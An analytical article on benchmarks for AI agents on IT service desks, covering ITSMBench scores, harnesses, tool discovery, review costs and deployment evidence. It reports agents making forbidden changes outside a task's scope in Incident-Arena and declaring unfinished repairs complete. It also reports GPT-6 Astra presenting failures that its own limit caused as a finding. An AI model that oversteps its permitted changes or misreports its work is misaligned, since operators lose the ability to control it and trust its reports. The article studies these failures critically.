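According to Artificial Analysis, the task's five checks confirm that both incidents are resolved, that the folder exists and holds exactly four files, and that the auditors have permission to view it. An agent could apparently leave the old report in place, write nonsense in the documents and still pass, unless the checks test more than the description mentions. But the checks are strict about the incidents' status, and an agent that closed them instead of resolving them would score zero.

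ITSMBench has 10 to 30 checks per task, which probably catch more unfinished work. The number alone doesn't prove this, because a longer task needs more checks for the same coverage. Kenji Tanaka's task has only two checks, but they cover both mistakes that Sonnet 4.5 made.

The third criticism is that all models share one harness, so each score reflects both the model and the harness. This is also true, and Atomicwork fairly points out that switching harnesses moved Opus 5's score on ITSMBench by seven points, more than the 5.5 points between the top two models in the EnterpriseOps-Gym paper. Esakkiraja and colleagues later strengthened the criticism by raising GPT-5.4's score on the ITSM tasks by 20 points just by rewriting the harness. Still, a shared harness makes models easier to compare, which is why Atomicwork uses the same harness, Pi, for every model in its own ranking charts.

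### Is finding the tools a real obstacle?

Atomicwork treats tool discovery as a major part of the job. Malay and colleagues concluded that planning, rather than tool discovery, is what limits agents. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 the tools each task needed plus 5, 10 or 15 distractors, which they had Claude select because they looked relevant. The average score rose slightly each time, by 0.07 to 2.35 points. The model produced 4% to 9% more output, perhaps because it spent some effort choosing tools.

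This shows that one model can ignore tools it doesn't need, but not that it could have found the ones it did need, because those were always in the list, with descriptions. The task about the network switch comes with 14 tools, so even with 15 distractors the agent would choose from only 29. An ITSMBench ticket that touches seven systems of average size would involve about 330 endpoints.

Giving the agent a list of tools also reveals part of the plan. The 14 tools for the network switch include tools for linking a change to an incident, updating a problem record and sending a notification. Reading the list could remind an agent that had forgotten about the problem record. Distractors weaken this hint but don't remove it. Malay and colleagues themselves describe the presence of a tool in another task as "a planning signal".

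An agent that has to search gets no such reminder. In AutomationBench, it enters keywords and receives up to five matching endpoints. If it searches for "quarantine" and the endpoint's description uses only "isolate", the agent may conclude that no such function exists. It also won't search a system unless it suspects that the system matters.

To measure the effect of searching, Shepard and Salimans ran the same models with three kinds of access. In the first, agents searched the applications' ordinary programming interfaces. In the second, they searched a set of simpler actions that Zapier had built. In the third, they received only the Zapier actions that the task needed.

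| Access | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Haiku 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Search ordinary interfaces | 9.6% | 1.5% |
| Search Zapier's actions | 12.8% | 2.0% |
| Receive the needed Zapier actions | 14.3% | 3.8% |

Removing the search raised Gemini 3.1 Pro's score by only 1.5 points, not much more than the one-point variation that Shepard and Salimans usually see between runs. Simplifying the interfaces helped it more. Even with exactly the right tools, it failed about 86% of the tasks, which fits Malay and colleagues' view that the main difficulty is something other than finding the right tools.

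Another check by Shepard and Salimans supports the same conclusion. To confirm that their tasks were solvable, they wrote hints explaining which endpoints to call and what kind of values to send, without giving the values. With these hints, small models such as Haiku scored roughly 80% to 100%, whereas Haiku scored only 3.8% when it had the right tools but no hints. Haiku therefore had little trouble using the tools once it had a guide to the steps.

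Atomicwork's own figures suggest that the main cause of failure varies by model. If its discovery and execution rates both count whole trials, slightly more than half of Opus 5's failures came from not finding the tools. Opus 5 had the lowest discovery rate of any model, so GLM-5.2 must have found the tools in at least 70 of every hundred attempts. It passed fewer than 20, so at least 50 of every hundred attempts failed after it had found them.

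The two sides may also be giving different names to the same mistake. In the invented version of Nadia Rahman's malware case, an agent that never suspects a stolen login session has no reason to look for Okta's sign-in records. Atomicwork would presumably count that as a discovery failure, since the agent didn't find a necessary interface, while Malay and colleagues would call it poor planning. In their setup, the sign-in tool would be on the list, and the agent might think to check it just because it was listed.

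Atomicwork could settle much of this by rerunning ITSMBench with the necessary endpoints supplied. If Opus 5's score rose from 46% to about 65%, finding the right endpoints would be a serious obstacle in itself, but if it rose by only two or three points, better search tools wouldn't help a service desk much. Atomicwork hasn't reported such a run, and Malay and colleagues haven't reported one in which agents had to search all 512 tools.

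### Current scores

The best score on ITSMBench, 50.56%, is almost the same as the best on Artificial Analysis's version of EnterpriseOps-Gym. This is a coincidence and doesn't mean the two tests are equally hard.

| Benchmark | Tasks | What the score measures | Best score |
|---|---|---|---|
| ITSMBench | 89 | Share of attempts that pass, almost certainly on every check | 50.56% (August 2026) |
| EnterpriseOps-Gym-AA | 1,117 | Share of attempts that pass every check | 51.1% (2 December 2026) |
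| ITBench-AA | 59 | Accuracy of the diagnosis, if it includes every true cause | 56.2% (28 November 2026) |

In the original EnterpriseOps-Gym paper, Claude Opus 4.5 had the best overall score, 37.4%, and Gemini-3-Flash had the best ITSM score, 28.5%. ITSM had the lowest pass rate of the eight areas on each of the three types of check. Models passed 54% of ITSM checks on the user's main goal, 51% of those on the consistency of records and only 30% of those on permissions and procedures.

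Artificial Analysis runs the tasks in its own harness, Stirrup, with the tools supplied and no distractors. According to its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, the results aren't directly comparable with the paper's. At the launch on 8 July 2026, Claude Fable 5 led, passing 51% of tasks and 79% of the checks within them. If every task had 5.3 checks and failures were independent, a model that passed 79% of checks would pass about 29% of tasks (0.79^5.3). The actual task pass rate is higher partly because many tasks have fewer checks, and probably also because failures cluster in the same tasks.

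At launch, agents scored lowest on HR (26%) and ITSM (28%), and scored 58% on email. These figures are apparently averages over the models tested. The 51% score is a poor guide to how well an agent would handle IT tickets because it also includes easier office work.

Nearly five months later, Fable 5 still led, with 51.1% on Artificial Analysis' *EnterpriseOps-Gym-AA Benchmark* as of 2 December, just ahead of Gemini 3.7 Flash at 50.4%. By then Artificial Analysis had also tested the much newer GPT-6.2 Astra, at least at low and medium thinking, and it wasn't in the top three. Newer models may have improved little at this kind of work, or some of the remaining tasks may have checks that reject reasonable solutions. The leaderboard's summary doesn't show which explanation is right.

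Models ranked quite differently on the two tests, so a company choosing one for its service desk could reach opposite conclusions depending on which test it used. GLM-5.2 scored 43% on EnterpriseOps-Gym-AA in July, only eight points behind the leader, but on ITSMBench it scored less than half as much as Opus 5. EnterpriseOps-Gym-AA supplies the tools, but that can't explain most of the drop if GLM-5.2 usually found them on ITSMBench anyway. ITSMBench's traps and larger number of checks are more likely reasons. Grok 4.5 came close to the top of ITSMBench, but Artificial Analysis reports that it underperformed on EnterpriseOps-Gym-AA because it sometimes got stuck calling the same tools repeatedly.

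ITBench-AA, by contrast, tests whether an agent can find the root causes of a failure in a cloud system. The agent receives a saved snapshot of the failing system, including its alerts, logs and a map of how its parts connect. It investigates with shell commands and submits a list of the causes it finds. It doesn't repair anything, so it can't damage the system. In one public task, users see errors on a website because a network rule blocks its front end, and the right answer is the name of that rule.

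An agent that misses any true cause scores zero. If it finds them all, any wrong causes it adds lower its score. Artificial Analysis averages the scores over three attempts at each task. An AI judge matches the names in the agent's answer to those in the answer key, but the rest of the scoring is arithmetic. An average of 56.2% can't be read as the share of incidents solved, because an agent could get it either by answering 56% of the incidents perfectly and failing the rest, or by finding every cause each time and adding nearly as many wrong ones.

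The best ITBench-AA score rose from 47% in May 2026 to 56.2% in late November, according to Artificial Analysis' *ITBench-AA Benchmark*. Claude Opus 4.7 led in May, and GPT-5.6 Sol at max thinking led in November, less than a point ahead of Step 5 Preview. Sol was well behind Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on ITSMBench, where Atomicwork tested it only up to xhigh thinking.

The tests also differ in how closely their scores would match results on new tasks of the same kind. EnterpriseOps-Gym-AA has 1,117 tasks, so a score near 50% has a margin of error of about three points, compared with about ten on ITSMBench. ITBench-AA has only 59 tasks, so its margin could be as large as 13 points, and the nine-point rise since May may overstate or understate progress in diagnosing faults.

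### The other ITSMBench

Vibrant Labs' benchmark has the same name as Atomicwork's but tests a different situation. Its 53 tasks take place in one ITSM system, and the agent gets 93 ready-made tools and a written policy. The benchmark is newer than EnterpriseOps-Gym, which supplied its tools and starting data. Vibrant Labs' page has no date, so it is unclear whether the benchmark came out before Atomicwork's.

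In a typical task, the agent starts a conversation with a colleague played by a language model, who might ask it to set up a new employee. The colleague doesn't volunteer details, so the agent has to work out what to ask. In Atomicwork's benchmark, the missing details are in other systems' records.

Vibrant Labs grades each attempt with a database comparison and an AI judge, and an agent has to pass both to get any credit. In the database, structured fields must match the reference solution exactly, while free text only has to mean the same thing.

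The number of tasks, 53 or 89, is the easiest way to tell which benchmark a score comes from. Vibrant Labs publishes its version for three testing frameworks. A recorded run gets the same result when replayed in any of them, but a live agent can score differently in each, so the company advises comparing models only within one framework.

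## What does the result say about using agents on a real service desk?

ITSMBench gives companies good reason not to let an agent close difficult tickets unchecked. It doesn't show what share of a real desk's tickets an agent would resolve, how well technicians would do on the same tasks, or how much damage the failed attempts would cause. Whether a 50% pass rate is useful depends largely on how easily a company can find the tickets the agent got wrong.

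### From 89 tasks to a normal queue

The tasks are probably harder than those in a normal queue, because they include no L1 questions and every task contains a trap. Atomicwork's release, however, presents them as requests that IT teams typically encounter.

The share of requests an agent handles successfully can vary a lot with the mix of requests a desk gets. Suppose an agent answers 95% of policy questions correctly, completes 80% of routine requests, and resolves 50% of tickets as hard as ITSMBench's. At a desk with 50% policy questions, 35% routine requests and 15% hard tickets, it would handle about 83% of the queue. At a desk that logs no policy questions and has 40% routine requests and 60% hard tickets, it would handle 62%. These rates are invented, but a company could estimate its own by sorting a few hundred recent tickets.

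In other ways, the simulated company is easier than a real one. A real login service may be down, or may reject requests that arrive too quickly. A user may open a second ticket or try her own fix while the agent is working. An agent can find the complications in ITSMBench's data in the records, but real technicians may also know things that nobody has written down, such as which server not to restart on payday.

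Real requests are often incomplete too. In *SiriusHelper*, Shen, Liu and colleagues (2026) describe an assistant for users of Tencent's data-processing platform. They tested it on 100 difficult tickets that the company's engineers picked from five months of work, and 55% of these lacked error logs or the text of the database query. The assistant can ask the user for missing details, but agents in ITSMBench may not be able to.

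Live systems also take time to recover after a repair. *Incident-Arena* (Fu, Drabla and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 20 repair jobs on three running applications: a chat service, an online shop and a business management system. Simulated users kept sending requests throughout. After each agent finished, the test software watched the service for three more minutes. It also restarted the affected part or triggered the fault again, and checked that the agent hadn't made any forbidden changes. Ten combinations of model and harness made 3,000 attempts in total, with an hour allowed for each attempt. The best, GPT-6 Astra at the xhigh thinking level, passed 64.3% of its attempts.

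In 1,638 attempts, the agent made every change in the reference solution, but only 59% of those attempts passed. In 340 of the failures, the service was still unhealthy when the agent stopped, usually because the fault had left a backlog or duplicate records that the agent hadn't cleared. In another 329, the agent failed a safety check, often because it kept changing settings after fixing the fault. ITSMBench checks the records in mocked databases, so it could pass some repairs that would fail on a live system.

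An agent could probably handle a larger share of a whole service desk queue than its ITSMBench score suggests, but it may do worse than that score on the hard tickets.

### No human score and no count of harm

Atomicwork hasn't reported how technicians do on the 89 tasks. The best agent would be far behind experienced technicians if they passed 95% of the tasks, but close to their level if they passed 60%. In the second case, some of the agent's and the technicians' failures would probably come from unclear tasks or overly strict checks.

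Other benchmarks do include human scores. Fu and colleagues cite DBA-Bench, a test of database repair in which human administrators safely repaired 93.4% of the faults and the best automated system repaired 17.9%. The gap on ITSMBench could be much smaller, but measuring it wouldn't take much work. At an hour per task, one technician could attempt all 89 in a little over two weeks, though a fair comparison would need several people.

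Atomicwork also doesn't report how often a failed attempt made things worse. An agent that reads the ticket and gives up scores zero, and so does one that deletes a server the payroll system needs, which leaves the technician with an outage to fix as well as the original job. Some of the verifiers check for unsafe or excessive changes, so Atomicwork could report how many failed trials failed one of those checks.

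In 448 of the 1,948 failures in Incident-Arena (23%), the agent had made a change to a setting that the task didn't permit. Not all of these changes would have caused harm. In 57 of the 439 cases with a detailed record, the agent changed the right setting but pushed it past its limit. Another 261 are more worrying, because the agent changed something in a different part of the system from the fault.

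Two agents with nearly the same pass rate can differ a lot in how often they fail by making forbidden changes. Averaged over all thinking levels, Opus 5 passed 36% of its Incident-Arena attempts and GPT-5.6 Sol passed 37%. But forbidden changes accounted for between a quarter and a third of Opus 5's failures, compared with about a tenth of Sol's. A company choosing between them by pass rate alone would miss this difference. Models with similar pass rates on ITSMBench could differ in the same way.

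### Does the benchmark prove that trusting agents invites a breach?

Vijay Rayapati, Atomicwork's chief executive, says in the company's release that ITSMBench "proves" that blindly trusting an AI agent is "an invitation for an enterprise security breach". The results support his advice against blind trust. The best model failed about half the tasks, and agents sometimes stopped partway through a task, so a company that accepted every ticket an agent closed would often be accepting failed or unfinished work.

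But the results don't prove the claim about breaches. To prove it, Atomicwork would have to count the failures that gave an attacker access or left an attacker in place. An agent that mishandled Nadia Rahman's malware alert might do either. An agent that replaced a laptop but didn't update the inventory probably wouldn't, yet it would also score zero. Atomicwork's results table has no separate score for security tasks.

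Atomicwork also doesn't mention any task in which an attacker hides instructions to the agent in a ticket or an email. Such an attack is one of the most direct ways blind trust could lead to a breach, so a benchmark meant to prove Rayapati's point should probably include one.

Rayapati goes further and calls the models "completely blind" to hidden security dangers in company workflows. That is hard to reconcile with his company's figures, since every task contains a trap and at least one model solved 73 of the 89. The models are unreliable at spotting traps, which is reason enough to supervise them.

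Outsiders could test the security claim with the published material. They would mark the verifiers where an agent's failure would expose data or leave an attacker with access, rerun the agents, and count how often each agent failed those verifiers.

### The makers' interest and the open tasks

Atomicwork benefits from the benchmark's main findings. The warning about unsupervised agents supports the case for its governed coworkers, and the finding that no single model is best at everything helps it sell a platform that can run several.

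Atomicwork's commercial interest has grown since the benchmark came out. On 6 November 2026, it opened a marketplace of "certified" AI coworkers. Rayapati told Dotson that most rival vendors "don't have much to show for their agents' effectiveness", but as of late September, Atomicwork's results table didn't include a score for any of its own coworkers. The certification covers a coworker's integrations and skills, but a buyer would learn more from comparing how many of the 89 tasks the coworker passes with how many the same model passes in Pi.

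Low scores are only partly good publicity for Atomicwork, because its AI coworkers also depend on language models. The company has published the tasks and checks, so critics can look for any that unfairly favour its conclusions.

That protection depends on somebody actually looking. No outside group appears to have published a rerun or a detailed critique by early December 2026.

Outside reviews can find serious problems in benchmarks. *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) lists the latest reviews by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. Epoch AI judged one benchmark sound and three flawed, and couldn't reach a verdict on four others because too little about them had been disclosed.

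### Public tasks and training data

Publishing the tasks also makes later scores harder to trust, because developers may train models on those tasks. The environments and automatic checks make deliberate training easier, since a model can attempt a task thousands of times and be graded each time.

The original scores are fairly safe from this problem, since the five models came out before the tasks did. A model released in 2027 might do better because it is better at IT work, or because its training data included the answers. If it had memorised the answers to nine tasks that it would otherwise fail, its score would rise by about ten points, more than Opus 5's lead over Sol in the results table.

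An agent with internet access could also look up a solution during the test. Fu and colleagues blocked their agents from code-hosting sites for this reason, and put new faults into the public applications they used. Atomicwork doesn't mention a similar block.

Specific Labs keeps models from memorising the tasks in its coding benchmark by using private code licensed from companies, but this makes the tasks harder for outsiders to inspect. ITSMBench could keep its 89 tasks public and add a private set. Testers could also change the names, records and causes in the public tasks. If a model scores much lower on the altered versions, it has probably memorised some of the originals.

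A company choosing an agent could do something similar by rebuilding 30 of its past tickets in a test environment, keeping them private, and running each candidate agent on them. Thirty tickets are too few to tell two similar agents apart, but they will show whether an agent can work with the company's own records and rules.

### Evidence from real tickets

Tencent deployed SiriusHelper in September 2025. It answers questions and diagnoses failed jobs, but people still make the repairs. Much of its work is therefore closer to Atomicwork's L1 than to ITSMBench's tasks.

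In one week of use, 33.5% of queries ended without a ticket. Shen and colleagues also report that, after adjusting for the platform's growth, the number of tickets fell by about 20.8% after the launch. This before-and-after comparison had no control group, so other changes at Tencent may have contributed to the drop. Users who gave up on the assistant without opening a ticket might also be counted as successes.

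SiriusHelper named the right cause of 73% of the 100 difficult tickets, and experts found its advice useful in 81% of cases. A language model with only basic background on Tencent's systems got 54% right. Adding one search of the company's documents raised this to only 57%, so most of the improvement came from searching repeatedly, filtering the results and checking proven procedures first. SiriusHelper also writes new procedures from closed tickets.

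In *ASTRA*, Javaji, Trabelsi and colleagues (2026) tested a system that writes fault reports for telecom equipment. It searches about 130,000 past tickets, reads the equipment's logs and consults technical documents. For 987 past tickets, an AI judge compared the system's reports with engineers' reports and scored them from 0 to 5. Because the test used old cases, it doesn't show how the reports would affect engineers' work.

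The reports averaged 4.94 for clarity but only 2.63 for accuracy. About 60% named at least the right area of the fault, but 11.7% gave the exact or nearly exact cause. Hardware faults were the hardest to diagnose, and only 32.2% of the reports on them named at least the right area. An engineer who trusted a report because it was clearly written would therefore often look for the wrong fault.

The agent that King and Mendis describe changes live ServiceNow systems, but a human approves every change first. It works with the permissions of the person using it, and the team can roll its changes back. King and Mendis work for the company that built it, so they have an interest in presenting it well. A heading in their article presents an 80% cut in the cost of building service catalogue items as an achievement, but in the text below it they write that they expect this cut once the agent builds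 all of these items. Their pilot involved a team of only four people.

Their practical advice is more convincing than the savings figure. They recommend starting with one repetitive job that follows clear rules and is easy to measure and reverse. Building a catalogue item fits this well, because the agent produces a form in about 20 seconds and a person can preview it before it goes live. A wrong form is easy to spot, unlike a forwarding rule the agent missed in somebody's mailbox.

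Atomicwork's own evidence from customers is about speed. It told Dotson that its automation grants access to an application in a median of 18 seconds when nobody has to approve the request, and about 2.5 hours when somebody does. Most of the wait seems to come from human approval, which a better model wouldn't shorten much. The figures don't show how often the right person got the right access.

### Would newer models remove the need for checking?

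In October 2026, Epoch AI tested six newer models on 11 tasks from its own staff's work, including designing graphics and drafting short research articles. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report in *We tried to automate Epoch* that the two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met an average of 65% of the requirements that Epoch AI would apply to an employee's work.

This isn't comparable with a pass rate on ITSMBench, because the models got credit for unfinished work. Hong and colleagues count an output that meets 65% of the requirements as a failed task, since a person still has to find and fix the mistakes. In one experiment, GPT-6 Astra set a limit so low that 22% of the runs couldn't return an answer, then presented those failures as a key finding about the models it was testing. A reviewer who read only the conclusions could easily have missed that the limit caused the failures.

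A month later, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that none of six models, including newer versions of ITSMBench's two leaders, met the employee standard. The paper tested research and design work, which is very different from IT tickets, so its result doesn't show how agents would do on a service desk. It does suggest that newer models' work still needs checking.

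Epoch AI dropped basic chart-making from its test because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try, and its staff now partly automate that step. A service desk could likewise hand agents one type of ticket at a time, as they become reliable enough at each.

### One hundred tickets at a 50% pass rate

Suppose a desk receives 100 L2 tickets, each of which would take a technician 20 minutes, and an agent resolves half of them, but nobody knows in advance which half. The table compares staff time under different conditions. The times are invented, and we assume for now that technicians and reviewers make no mistakes.

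| Who does the work | Calculation | Staff time |
|---|---|---|
| Technicians only | 100 × 20 | 2,000 minutes |
| Agent, and each check takes 4 minutes | 100 × 4 + 50 × 20 | 1,400 minutes |
| Agent, and each check takes 15 minutes | 100 × 15 + 50 × 20 | 2,500 minutes |
| Agent without review, and each wrong closure later costs 25 minutes | 50 × 25 | 1,250 minutes |
| Agent without review, and each wrong closure later costs 2 hours | 50 × 120 | 6,000 minutes |

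The agent resolves half the tickets in all four of its rows, so the staff time it saves depends on how long its work takes to check. With quick checks, it saves 30% of the staff's time, but if a check takes more than 10 minutes, the desk would be better off without it. That break-even point is the handling time multiplied by the pass rate (20 minutes × 0.5). If the agent resolved 80% of the tickets, the break-even point would be 16 minutes.

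Skipping the review seems best when mistakes are easy to fix, for instance when a user replies that her mailbox still doesn't work. It becomes a bad choice once the average wrong closure takes more than 40 minutes to put right. Because that is an average, one missed attacker could outweigh the savings from hundreds of ordinary tickets. The model's fees matter much less. Opus 5 at high thinking in Claude Code cost $1.75 per trial, so running it on all 100 tickets would cost $175.

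Failed attempts can also do damage that someone has to undo. If undoing each one took 10 minutes, the 1,400 minutes in the table would rise to 1,900, eliminating nearly all of the saving. A company therefore needs to know how often failures cause harm.

Reviewers also miss some wrong closures. If they took 4 minutes per ticket and caught only 40 of the 50 wrong closures, each of the 10 they missed might add two hours of work later. The total would then be 2,400 minutes (400 + 40 × 20 + 10 × 120), which is more than technicians alone would need.

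But technicians make mistakes too. If they got 10% of tickets wrong, and each mistake later took as much time as one of the agent's, the technicians-only total would rise to 3,200 minutes. The agent with imperfect review would take 2,880 minutes, including the time for four mistakes among the 40 tickets that technicians redo. The agent would then be the better choice, so knowing the missing human score could change a company's decision.

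An agent's report that it has finished is an unreliable check on its work. In Incident-Arena's tasks with several faults, agents made only part of the reference repair in 595 attempts. They declared 549 of those repairs complete, but only 15 of the 595 passed. Across eight models, more thinking raised the pass rate only from 39.2% at the lowest level to 43.8% at the highest, while the average cost more than doubled. A company that used a second model as a reviewer would have to test that model too. When Fu and colleagues used AI judges to look for cheating by agents, the judges sometimes agreed poorly with one another.

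Having a human approve each change, as King and Mendis do, prevents many harmful actions. It is less useful against unfinished work, because the reviewer sees only the changes the agent proposes. If an agent asks to reset Nadia's password and end the attacker's session, the reviewer approves both requests, which are correct, without learning that the forwarding rule is still in her mailbox.

To catch omissions, the reviewer needs a separate list of what a finished job includes. When an employee leaves, that list is easy to write, and a program can check the person's accounts, equipment and on-call shifts in seconds. For an unfamiliar security alert, writing the list means repeating most of the investigation, so the review may take as long as resolving the ticket.
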